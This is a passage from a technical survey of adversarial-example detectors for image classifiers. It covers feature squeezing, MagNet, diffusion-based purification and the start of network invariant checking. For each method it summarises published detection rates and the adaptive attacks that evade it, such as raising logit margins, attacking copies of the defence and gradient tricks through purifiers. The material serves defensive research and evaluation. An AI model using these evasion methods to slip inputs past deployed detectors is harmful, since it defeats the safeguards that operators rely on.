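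The conference version lowered the MNIST threshold to 0.0029, about a hundredth of the earlier value, which would flag the second image too. The threshold can be this strict because the MNIST network is extremely confident on ordinary digits and squeezing barely changes its output. The conference version uses much higher thresholds for colour images, 1.1402 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 for ImageNet, because squeezing greatly changes the prediction for a few percent of ordinary photographs. At 1.1402, up to 57% of the probability can move between classes without an alarm. For example, the detector will accept an image that the network assigns to class A with certainty even if the network assigns the squeezed copy to class B with 55% probability.

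### Results against attackers who did not know of the detector

In the main tests, Xu and colleagues ran eleven attacks on 100 correctly classified images from each dataset, as a zero-knowledge attacker would. They used half of the data for training, setting each threshold so that no more than 5% of the ordinary images in that half scored above it, and measured detection on the other half.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Detection rate | False positive rate | ROC-AUC |
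|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit depth, median | 98.2% | 4.0% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit depth, median, non-local means | 84.5% | 4.9% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 5-bit depth, median, non-local means | 85.9% | 8.3% | 0.942 |

They got these results without training on any adversarial examples, whereas Feinman and colleagues' combined density and dropout detector needed them for training. Each squeezer requires one extra classification at run time. The follow-up note *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (May 2017) reported that an even simpler version, which compared the original only with a smoothed copy, reached 98.80% accuracy on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against Carlini-Wagner attacks.

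The averages hide large differences between attacks. Where Xu and colleagues ran an attack with two different target classes, the table gives both rates.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 21% | 43% |
| BIM | 98% | 55% | 64% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 77% | 79% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 100%, 100% | 98%, 100% | 98%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 92%, 100% |
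| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 91%, 94% | 98%, 100% | 98%, 100% |
| JSMA | 100%, 100% | 84%, 89% | not tested |

Each figure rests on roughly 50 examples, so differences of a few points mean little. The failures on colour images are far larger, and they occur on FGSM and BIM, which are among the oldest and fastest attacks. Xu and colleagues suspected that these two attacks make larger changes than the squeezers can undo. Their measurements support this for FGSM, whose mean distortion on CIFAR-10 was 0.86, against 0.29 to 0.36 for the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. They do not support it for BIM, whose mean distortion was 0.37. The detector caught the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack almost every time, even though that attack's mean distortion was larger, at 0.45 to 0.53.

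Another possible reason is that FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were the only untargeted attacks in the test. An untargeted attack tends to push an image into a class that the network already gave a relatively high score, and the network may well give a blurred copy the same label.

### An attack that takes the squeezers into account

*Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Warren He and colleagues, tested the early version of the detector against an attacker with perfect knowledge. The attacker needs an image that gets nearly the same wrong prediction as its squeezed copies.

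Rounding hinders gradient descent, which relies on how the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. With the 1-bit filter, pixels at 0.30 and 0.31 both become 0, so the output does not change. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps between rounded values, so it doesn't show an attacker which way to change a pixel. This is a case of masked gradients, because the adversarial examples still exist. Rounding erases a change that stays between two boundaries but magnifies one that crosses a boundary. With 3 bits, for example, pixels at 0.35 and 0.36 become 0.286 and 0.429. Every pixel is then within about 0.07 of a boundary, so an attacker only has to push enough pixels across.

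He and colleagues avoided the flat steps by leaving rounding out of the gradient calculation. They optimised the image against the plain network and the median-smoothed one together, restarting from several random points. They kept only images that still fooled the classifier and had a detector score below 0.3076 with the rounded copy included. They also searched the rounded images directly, by treating each pixel as a random draw from the permitted values and adjusting the probabilities. This too succeeded against bit-depth reduction on every MNIST image, though with more distortion.

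The attack targeted each squeezer separately and then the combined detector, using up to 100 test images from each dataset. It succeeded on every image in all the cases below.

| Target of the attack | MNIST distortion | CIFAR-10 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Bit-depth reduction (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing, 2 by 2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
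| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Bit-depth reduction provides most of the combined detector's resistance to attack, and median smoothing adds little on either dataset. On MNIST, evading the combination takes only 23% more distortion than evading bit-depth reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 the combination was apparently easier to evade than bit-depth reduction alone, which the defences themselves can't easily explain. An image that evades the combined detector generally has to fool the network after rounding too, so the distortion of 0.945 reported for bit-depth reduction alone is probably too high. The attack on bit depth relied on chance to get past the rounding and had not found the closest examples.

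He and colleagues described the MNIST distortion as still very small. That is generous, since Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice something wrong with a digit at 3.81. The CIFAR-10 result is more damaging because a distortion of 0.601 is hard to see in a colour picture, and the adversarial images had an average score of 0.168, below the 0.225 average for ordinary images. A threshold low enough to reject the typical adversarial image would probably also reject a large share of ordinary ones.

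### The reply

Xu and colleagues responded in the conference version of their paper by running He and colleagues' code, which He's group had shared with them, against their own MNIST network with the stricter threshold of 0.0029. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class counted, 44% when the target was the next class in the list, and 24% when the target was the class the network gave the lowest probability. Xu and colleagues attributed the drop from 100% to the different network and the lower threshold.

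They then replaced the 1-bit filter's fixed cutoff of 0.5 with one drawn at random around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0625, so that an attacker could not know the exact squeezer in advance. They also tested an attacker who prepares for this by searching for images that pass at cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once.

| Attacker's goal | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff | Random cutoff, prepared attacker |
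|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 68% | 17% | 46.5% |
| Next class | 44% | 16% | 34.5% |
| Least likely class | 24% | 8% | 28.5% |

Randomness helped a good deal against an attacker who ignored it, but much less against one who prepared for it. When targeting the least likely class, the prepared attacker did slightly better than the original attack had against the fixed cutoff. The successful examples were more distorted, however. When any wrong class counted as success, their mean distortion was 3.63, compared with 2.80 against the fixed cutoff, and Xu and colleagues found that many of the images were unrecognisable or looked suspicious.

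Xu's average distortion of 2.80 and He and colleagues' 4.76 cover different sets of images, so they don't necessarily conflict, even though the detector with the stricter threshold seems to need less distortion. He's attack succeeded on every image, so 4.76 includes the difficult ones. Xu's average leaves out the 32% of images on which the attack failed, which probably needed the largest changes. The networks and thresholds also differed, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

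Xu and colleagues put more weight on the attack's success rate after clipping the finished adversarial images so that no pixel had changed by more than 0.3, a common limit for MNIST. The rate fell to 1% for attacks aiming for any wrong class and 0% for both targeted versions. This is weak evidence about an attacker who works under that limit from the start. The attack minimises L2 distortion, which favours large changes to a few pixels (the largest change averaged 0.79 or more), and clipping removes much of that change. A fair test would search for the best adversarial image within the limit.

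In their reply, Xu and colleagues repeated the test only on MNIST, not on the colour datasets. The attack needs squeezers that it can differentiate or at least approximate, and they had no such implementation of non-local means. Squeezing works best on MNIST because its images are nearly black and white. Neither group showed that the conference version resists an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Its CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402 is also far above the score of 0.168 that He and colleagues had reached, which leaves an attacker plenty of room.

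### Raising the confidence is enough

An attacker does not even need to model the squeezers. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, attacked the conference version's detectors for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the same networks and thresholds, using standard attacks at higher strength. For the Carlini-Wagner attack this meant raising k, the margin by which the wrong class must lead in the logits. Xu and colleagues had used a margin of 10. The results for 100 images from each dataset, with any wrong class allowed, were:

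| Dataset | Margin k | Evades the detector | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

Squeezing removes part of the adversarial change, which lowers the wrong class's lead in the logits. If the lead was small, the true class comes out ahead again and the two predictions disagree. If squeezing cuts the lead from 40 to 15, the softmax output hardly changes, because it is almost 1 for the wrong class before and after. The L1 score is then close to zero, well under even the MNIST threshold of 0.0029.

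The 32% on CIFAR-10 at the original margin is for the untargeted attack. Xu and colleagues had detected every Carlini-Wagner L2 example on that dataset, but they ran only the targeted form of the attack. Sharma and Chen's targeted results agree with theirs, since none of those examples evaded the detector at the same margin. The untargeted attack is easier to carry out, and in this test it was also harder to detect.

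Sharma and Chen did better still on MNIST with EAD, a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that also penalises the L1 size of the change and so concentrates it in fewer pixels. It evaded the detector on 80% of images at a margin of 20, with a distortion of 2.77. They reported that EAD beat the standard version in all cases, but on CIFAR-10 the two had nearly the same success rates at margins of 30 and above. BIM also reached 100% on both datasets when any wrong class counted as a success. The largest change it had to make to any pixel was 0.07 on CIFAR-10, but the limit had to be 0.9 on MNIST, which visibly spoils the digit. The attacks with high logit margins are therefore the main threat on MNIST.

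Local intrinsic dimensionality failed in the same way. A detection rate measured at a single attack strength says little about either method.

### Detectors that compare transformed inputs since 2025

Feature squeezing is still a common baseline. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) runs it with a 2 by 2 median filter and the L1 score, and sets the threshold at a 20% false positive rate, four times the rate Xu and colleagues aimed for. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) calls it one of the best-established detectors based on filtering, but says such methods apply only to image classifiers and that attackers can devise ways around them. The limit to images comes from these filters more than from the idea. Xu and colleagues pointed to related work that corrects the spelling of text before passing it to a toxic-comment filter, and that lowers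 the sampling rate of recorded voice commands.

Later detectors mostly use a different transformation and compare a different quantity. MagNet (2017) already made a similar comparison of outputs, using a trained autoencoder instead of fixed filters. A detector in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) slides a mask across the image and flags inputs whose classification becomes unstable as the mask moves. *AEGIS* (2026), which surveys this family, criticizes most of these detectors for relying on a small set of instability measures and ignoring what the image shows.

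Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, apply the idea to CLIP. They blur the image with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes, and measure the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for the original and the blurred copy. A low similarity marks the input as adversarial. In their tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, the features of ordinary images changed gradually as the filter removed more detail, even when the images had random noise of up to 4/255 per pixel. The features of adversarial images changed abruptly, even when the adversarial changes were only 1/255.

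They trace this to CLIP's sensitivity to fine detail, which is where attacks concentrate their changes. An attacker could try to evade the filter by changing only the broad shapes. Nie and colleagues found that this took changes of about 16/255 to do as much damage as changes of 2/255 to the fine detail, and that it left visible wavy patterns. This makes evasion harder, at least for an attacker who changes only the low frequencies.

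Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image or describe it in words, have no fixed list of class probabilities to compare, so *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) compares image features first and text afterwards. The detector makes ten altered copies of the image by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and JPEG compression, and checks whether the model's image encoder gives them similar features to the original. If the features are similar, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, the model describes all eleven versions, and the detector checks whether the descriptions agree. If the image still looks suspicious, a separate language model merges the descriptions into one answer.

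Running the checks in stages saves time. The feature check adds about 0.1 seconds to a description that takes 1.8 seconds, while an image that goes through every stage takes 22.9 seconds. In tests on three models, the detector passed 93% to 96% of ordinary images and caught at least 91% of adversarial ones. But when 95% of the inputs were ordinary, only about 57% of the images it flagged were adversarial. A false alarm matters less here than in a system that rejects inputs, because it mostly adds processing time.

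One of the three attacks in that test, M-Attack, uses random crops while it builds the adversarial image. Against it, a version of the defence that used only crops produced descriptions that matched the true captions no better than the undefended model's (0.359 against 0.360 on a similarity scale where clean images reach 0.72). The mixture of transformations reached 0.673, and blurring alone reached 0.707. An attacker who prepares for a transformation can defeat it, as He and colleagues found with median smoothing. M-Attack uses only one of the four transformations in the mixture, so the test does not show how the mixture would perform against an attack designed for all four.

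The prompt-matching detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far includes a similar check, which measures how much an image's matches with the text prompts change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred, or its contrast is adjusted. This check helped more than any other group of measurements they added to their basic statistics, raising the detection rate on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 74% to 88% at a 5% false positive rate. It also more than doubles the running time, from about 13 to 29 milliseconds per image, because the encoder must process four versions of each image.

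They also tested the whole detector against attacks that took it into account. In the standard tests, where attackers ignored the detector, its ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 was at least 0.976 for every attack and encoder. Under the adaptive attacks, it averaged 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, a similar set of larger pictures. These averages were far below the standard results but better than those of the density and distance scores in the same comparison, which averaged between 0.65 and 0.75.

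## How MagNet measures what an autoencoder fails to rebuild

MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses an autoencoder trained on ordinary images, whereas feature squeezing simplifies an image with fixed filters. Meng and Chen assumed, as Feinman and colleagues did, that ordinary data lie near a low-dimensional manifold and that adversarial examples very probably lie off it.

The MagNet paper gives two reasons why a classifier mislabels an adversarial example. If the example is far from the manifold of normal images, the classifier can't decline it and must output some class. If it is close, the classifier may generalise badly just outside the region it was trained on. MagNet has a component for each case. Detectors reject images that are far from the manifold, and a "reformer" moves nearby images back towards it. The name compares the manifold to a magnet, which pulls in nearby iron particles but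 can't move distant ones.

MagNet uses only the classifier's output and is trained only on ordinary images. A defender can therefore add it to an existing classifier without retraining the classifier or guessing which attacks to expect.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the image into an internal representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation back into an image. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the image and the output, ae(x), over many ordinary images. The detector's score is the size of what is left over:

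E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

The autoencoder should reproduce an image that resembles the training data almost exactly, and an unfamiliar one with a larger error. Meng and Chen measured the error with both the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) and the L2 distance, because each is sensitive to a different kind of error. If the autoencoder gets 100 pixels wrong by 0.02 each, the L1 error is 2.0 and the L2 error is 0.2. If it gets one pixel wrong by 0.9, both errors are 0.9. With thresholds of 1.5 for L1 and 0.5 for L2, only the L1 detector would flag the scattered error, and only the L2 detector would flag the concentrated one.

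Meng and Chen set the thresholds so that each MNIST detector rejected at most 0.1% of held-out ordinary images and the CIFAR-10 reconstruction detector rejected at most 0.5%. Xu and colleagues had allowed 5%.

Reconstruction error measures distance from the manifold only if the autoencoder can't also copy images that lie off it, and MagNet's autoencoders were not very restricted. One of the two MNIST networks compresses the 784 pixels into 588 numbers, but the other holds 2,352 numbers in its middle layers. The CIFAR-10 network holds 3,072, as many as the image itself. That is enough room to copy almost anything, so only its small number of filters and its training can restrict it. Meng and Chen trained it to remove slight noise that they added to the CIFAR-10 images. Its reconstruction error therefore probably reflects how noisy an image looks more than how far it is from real photographs.

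### The divergence between two predictions

Some adversarial examples have a small reconstruction error but still change class when the autoencoder rebuilds them. MagNet's other detector looks for this by classifying both x and ae(x) and comparing the probabilities, much as feature squeezing does with its filtered copies. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P, M) + ½ · KL(Q, M), with M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P, M) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Mᵢ)

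P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and log 2, or about 0.693, when no class has a nonzero probability in both. For P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.2, 0.8), M is (0.55, 0.45) and the divergence is 0.275.

Softmax flattens large logit differences, so its output can barely change even when the top logit's lead over the others shrinks a lot after the autoencoder rebuilds the image. Meng and Chen therefore divided the logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. The table shows the effect for two classes, where the "gap" is the top logit's lead.

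| Gap on x, gap on ae(x) | Top probabilities at T = 1 | Divergence | Top probabilities at T = 10 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5 | 0.9997, 0.9933 | 0.0018 | 0.690, 0.622 | 0.0025 |
| 20, 10 | almost 1, 0.99995 | 0.000016 | 0.881, 0.731 | 0.018 |

Halving a lead of 20 barely changes the probabilities at T = 1, but at T = 10 the divergence is over a thousand times larger. A high temperature works less well when the adversarial example has only just crossed the decision boundary. Suppose the wrong class leads by 0.5 and rebuilding the image puts it 5 behind. Its probability falls from 0.62 to 0.007 at T = 1, but only from 0.503 to 0.469 at T = 40. In Meng and Chen's tests, low temperatures did better on low-confidence examples and high temperatures on high-confidence ones, and they used both.

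### The order of the checks

On CIFAR-10, an input goes through these steps:

1. The autoencoder rebuilds x, and a detector computes the L1 reconstruction error.
2. The classifier labels x and ae(x), and two more detectors compute the divergence at T = 10 and T = 40.
3. MagNet rejects x if any of the three scores is above its threshold.
4. Otherwise the reformer, which is also an autoencoder, passes its rebuilt image to the classifier, and the label of that image is the output.

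The MNIST version leaves out the divergence and uses two reconstruction detectors, one with L1 and one with L2.

The last step means the classifier never labels an accepted image directly, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images. With MagNet, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 drop amounts to about 40% more errors, though Meng and Chen called it small.

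### The original results

Meng and Chen's published figures for MagNet count an adversarial example as handled if a detector rejected it or the classifier labelled its rebuilt version correctly, so they are not detection rates. The attacks were all untargeted and came from a zero-knowledge attacker, whom the paper calls a black-box attacker.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
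|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 77.5% |

MagNet handled over 99% of the examples from nine of the ten MNIST attacks. Six of those nine were FGSM and BIM attacks so weak that the undefended classifier still labelled 72% to 97% of the images correctly. The FGSM attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.01, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25. The attacks in the table are better evidence of how well MagNet works. On CIFAR-10 the FGSM and BIM attacks were stronger, and MagNet handled 76.3% to 100% of their examples.

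Meng and Chen also varied the confidence of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, the setting that later attacks used to defeat feature squeezing and local intrinsic dimensionality. MagNet's accuracy stayed above 99% on MNIST at every confidence from 0 to 40, and above 80% on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 100. The reformer corrects low-confidence examples, which are close to ordinary images, and the detectors catch high-confidence examples, which need larger changes. In between, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dips because the reformer starts to fail before the detectors start to work. The paper describes this dip as a window of opportunity for the attacker.

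### A random autoencoder as a secret key

Meng and Chen did not expect MagNet to stop an attacker with perfect knowledge. The reformer and the classifier together form another classifier, which has adversarial examples as long as it is imperfect. When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on this combination, the attack fooled the reformer every time.

MagNet is designed instead to defend against an attacker with limited knowledge, using an idea from cryptography. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows the algorithm, because the key is secret and there are too many keys to try. In MagNet, the autoencoder's parameters are the key. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each session or even each image. This works if an example made for one autoencoder rarely fools another, and if the attacker can't feasibly make one that fools them all.

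Autoencoders trained on the same images for the same purpose tend to behave alike, so the training objective has a term that pushes them apart:

L(x) = Σᵢ MSE( x, aeᵢ(x) ) − α · Σᵢ MSE( aeᵢ(x), average of all aeⱼ(x) )

MSE is the mean squared error, and α sets how much weight the loss gives to differences between the autoencoders. For example, two autoencoders might rebuild a pixel of 0.50. If both output 0.45, the first sum is 0.005, the second is 0, and the loss is 0.005. If one outputs 0.45 and the other 0.55, the first sum is still 0.005, but each output is 0.05 from their average, so the second sum is also 0.005. With α = 0.2, the value in the paper, the loss falls to 0.004. Training therefore favours autoencoders whose errors go in different directions.

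Meng and Chen tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders. Accuracy was 0% (0.1% in one case) when the attacker and the defender used the same autoencoder, and between 90.5% and 94.1% when they used different ones. When the defender chose at random, accuracy was about 81%, the paper's main result for this setting.

The 81% mostly reflects the odds of guessing the right autoencoder. The attacker does so one time in eight, and 7/8 of 92.5% is 81%. The number that matters is the 92.5%, the accuracy when the attacker guesses wrong, and the test favored the defender. The attack used a confidence of 0, and such examples transfer less readily than high-confidence ones. Each example also targeted only one autoencoder, although the paper's argument depends on attackers being unable to fool all of them together. The test left out the detectors as well, because the standard attack could not handle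 several networks making separate decisions.

### Attacking copies of the defence

Carlini and Wagner ran the missing experiment within months. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for one image that would get past all of them. Their objective adds up the penalties over the copies:

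minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ ℓ( Rⱼ(x′) ) + d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0 )

Here Rⱼ is a copy of the reformer, Dⱼ a copy of a detector, and τⱼ its threshold. The first sum makes the classifier give the wrong label after each reformer has rebuilt the image, and the second keeps every detector from flagging the image. Carlini and Wagner then submitted the images to a defender with 16 different autoencoders. Meng and Chen's published code did not cover CIFAR-10, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt that version from the MagNet paper's description.

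| Dataset | Defence | Success | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

The attacks each targeted a randomly chosen wrong class and used the first thousand test images. With MagNet in place, the attacker had to change the images 37% more on MNIST and 50% more on CIFAR-10, but a distortion of 0.45 on a small colour picture is still hard to see. Carlini and Wagner had not tuned the attack, so a more careful one would probably need less distortion.

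The comparison with ciphers fails because two autoencoders can have entirely different parameters and still do nearly the same thing to an image, since both have learned to reproduce the same data. With a cipher, a key that is wrong by one digit yields nonsense, so an attacker learns nothing about the right key by trying wrong ones. The diversity term can't change this much, because every autoencoder must still rebuild ordinary images accurately. An attacker who knows the training procedure can also train as many autoencoders as they like, and an image that fools 32 of them will very likely fool another. Carlini and Wagner concluded that anyone claiming security against a limited-knowledge attacker should test with adversarial examples made on a copy of the defence, since examples made on the bare classifier understate what such an attacker can do.

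They also attacked APE-GAN, a similar defence that rebuilds images with a generator network instead of an autoencoder. The defence failed on every image. The generator was supposed to bring images back to the manifold, but they found that its rebuilt images were about 35% further from the originals than the adversarial images were. It also made faint lines introduced by the attack more pronounced.

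### Evading MagNet without knowing about it

The attack on copies requires an attacker who knows that MagNet is in use. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) removed that requirement by attacking only the undefended classifier and then submitting the results to MagNet. It used EAD, the L1-penalising attack that also evaded feature squeezing. With the best settings, about 90% of the MNIST examples and 80% of the CIFAR-10 examples got past MagNet, compared with 10% and 52% for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner L2 attack.

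Because of its L1 penalty, EAD undoes every pixel change smaller than a set amount after each step of its search and shrinks the rest by that amount. This leaves fewer small changes scattered over unimportant pixels and stronger changes where they affect the label. Lu and colleagues credited the attack's success to this, which is plausible because a denoising autoencoder is best at removing small, scattered changes.

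EAD's examples were also more distorted, at 2.80 against 1.48 on MNIST and 0.81 against 0.13 on CIFAR-10. This can't be the whole explanation, because raising the Carlini-Wagner attack's confidence, and so its distortion, step by step to 40 on MNIST never got it above 10%. EAD worked best at a confidence of about 15, in the middle range where the reformer no longer works and the detectors are not yet effective.

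Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen MagNet on MNIST, with suggestions from Meng. They added the two divergence detectors, which the original MNIST version lacked, and gave the autoencoders 256 filters per layer instead of 3.

| MagNet version on MNIST | Best EAD success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.2% | 99.1% |
| With divergence detectors | 55.6% | 97.8% |
| With 256 filters | 94.3% | 99.2% |
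| With both | 66.3% | 97.6% |

The divergence detectors helped, though more than half of the examples still passed. The larger autoencoders helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack but made EAD slightly more successful, and on CIFAR-10 they raised EAD's success rate from 79.8% to 93.7%. A more capable autoencoder reproduces its input more faithfully, probably including the adversarial change.

These numbers all come from a MagNet that Lu and colleagues trained themselves, and they could not reproduce the original results. On CIFAR-10, their copy let through about half of the Carlini-Wagner examples at the worst confidence setting, while Meng and Chen's let through less than a fifth. Some of EAD's success on CIFAR-10 may be due to the weaker copy. On MNIST, the gap between EAD and Carlini-Wagner is too large for that to matter much.

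### Rebuilding images with diffusion models

Researchers have kept developing the reformer for longer than the detectors. They now call the idea adversarial purification, and since 2021 they have mostly replaced the autoencoder with a much stronger generative model. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) includes MagNet's two-part design as an option, in which a detection step lets ordinary images skip purification. This raises accuracy on those images.

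The best-known purifier is DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps, which lets it turn pure noise into a realistic picture. DiffPure adds enough random noise to the input to mask the adversarial change, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. The paper reported better results than earlier defences under several adaptive attacks, but listed running time as a major limitation. *Keep It Real* (2025), on purifiers built from learned image compression, still relies on the idea of a manifold, describing both kinds of purifier as projecting adversarial examples back onto the manifold of natural images.

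Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argued in *DiffBreak* that an adaptive attack breaks this projection. Each step of the diffusion model depends on the image it receives, so an attacker who follows the gradient back through every step steers the diffusion model as well as the classifier, until the diffusion model itself produces images of the wrong class. APE-GAN's generator had failed in much the same way in 2017.

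Kassis and colleagues found two flaws in earlier tests that had made DiffPure look strong. The code computed the gradients inaccurately, and the tests purified the final adversarial image only once, although the random noise makes the result differ each time. On CIFAR-10, with no pixel changed by more than 8/255, correcting the gradients alone lowered the best previous estimate of accuracy under attack from 62.1% to 48.1%. Accuracy was 17.2% when a single mistake in ten purifications counted as a success for the attacker, who can often submit the same image again. It was 39.5% when the ten purified copies voted on the label.

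A different attack then defeated the vote too. It makes broad, smooth changes to the image, which random noise does not hide well, and limits them with a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a cap on each pixel. This limit is meant to prevent the visible patterns that Nie and colleagues had found when smooth changes were strong enough to fool CLIP. Accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with 128 purified copies voting, and to 0% on ImageNet.

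Newer purifiers do better on this attack. *TARO* (2026) found that two standard diffusion purifiers had 0.0% accuracy against it on CIFAR-10, while its own method kept substantially more. That result comes from the defense's own paper, as did DiffPure's first results. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives reason to doubt the projection picture in general. It mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they rarely return an adversarial image to its clean original, and more often smooth or redirect the change.

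### Detectors built on generative models

Purifiers only try to correct the label, but a few recent systems also use the rebuilt image to detect an attack, as MagNet did. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, used a diffusion model to turn each image into noise and back, then trained a classifier to tell rebuilt ordinary images from rebuilt adversarial ones. On ImageNet the ROC-AUC was at least 0.99 for FGSM and PGD at every strength they tried. For Carlini-Wagner it was 0.96, and the detector caught 90% of the adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 12% of ordinary images.

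Unlike MagNet, this detector needs adversarial examples for training, and Lorenz and colleagues found that it transferred very poorly to attacks missing from its training set. They recommend it only as a complement to other defences, partly because of its limits against adaptive attacks. The detector is also slow, and cutting the denoising steps from 1,000 to 250 reduced accuracy on weak PGD examples from 93% to 53%, about the level of guessing. The experiment shows only that these particular attacks leave traces a trained classifier can find, though Lorenz and colleagues took the results as evidence that adversarial examples lie off the manifold the diffusion model has learned.

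Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, came closer to MagNet's original score. Their model is a flow, a network v(x, t) that gives the direction and speed in which to move an image x at time t, so that it travels from an adversarial example at t = 0 to the clean version at t = 1. Training uses straight paths, and the correct velocity is simply the clean image minus the adversarial one. The detector's score is the squared length of the velocity at the start:

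D(x) = ‖v(x, 0)‖²

This is roughly the size of the correction the network predicts for the image, so it is a reconstruction error computed in one step. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it detected PGD examples almost perfectly. BEYOND, an existing detector that compares an image with slightly altered copies, generally did better on Carlini-Wagner examples, which involve smaller changes.

Collaert and colleagues tested detection only against a zero-knowledge attacker, but they tested purification against an informed one. With the purifier trained on PGD examples, accuracy on CIFAR-10 PGD images was 92% when the attacker ignored the purifier and 1.2% when the attacker took it into account. With a version that adds random noise, accuracy against the informed attacker was 43%, or 22% if an image counted as wrong when any of ten tries failed. The detection score uses the same kind of velocity network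 that the informed attacker exploited in the purifier, so there is little reason to expect the score to resist an attacker who includes it in the objective.

Adaptive tests of reconstruction error itself are now appearing in the detection of AI-generated images. These detectors flag images with a small error, because a generative model rebuilds its own kind of image unusually well, so the attacker tries to make the error larger. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that imperceptible changes do this and reduce the detectors to near-random accuracy. The changes transferred between generative models and between detection methods, and neither adversarial training nor diffusion-based purification stopped them. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) makes a similar criticism of detectors that need no training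 because they take the error from the generator's own autoencoder. As in the detection of product defects, these attackers have an easier task than attackers of MagNet, who must also fool a classifier.

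## How network invariant checking tests whether the layers behave as usual

Feature squeezing and MagNet work from images and from the classifier's output. Network invariant checking also watches the layers in between. It learns how each layer behaves on ordinary images and how one layer's behaviour goes with the next one's, and it flags an input that breaks either pattern. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, presented the method at a security conference in February 2019. (Shiqing Ma, the first author, is a different person from the Ma who proposed local intrinsic dimensionality.)

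### Invariants in programs and in networks

In software, an invariant is a condition that must hold whenever a program reaches a certain point. The NIC paper gives the example of a function that computes Fibonacci numbers by calling itself. Its input can't be negative, so the programmer can add a check that stops the program if it is. Only two lines in the program call the function, so a second check can confirm that the call came from one of them. The first check catches corrupted data, and the second catches control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker diverts a running program to code it shouldn't reach.

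A neural network is a program that loops over its layers, computes a number for each neuron and, with ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. An attacker can interfere with it in two ways. They can cause unusual numbers at a layer, which corresponds to corrupting a program's data, or activate a different set of neurons, which corresponds to hijacking its control flow. Ma and colleagues call these the activation value channel and the provenance channel, respectively. A neuron is active if its output is not zero, and a layer's provenance is the relation between its active neurons and those in the previous layer.

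The conference slides by Ma and colleagues illustrate both with a small network that has two hidden layers of four neurons each.

| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digit 1 | 20, 30, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 0, 0 |
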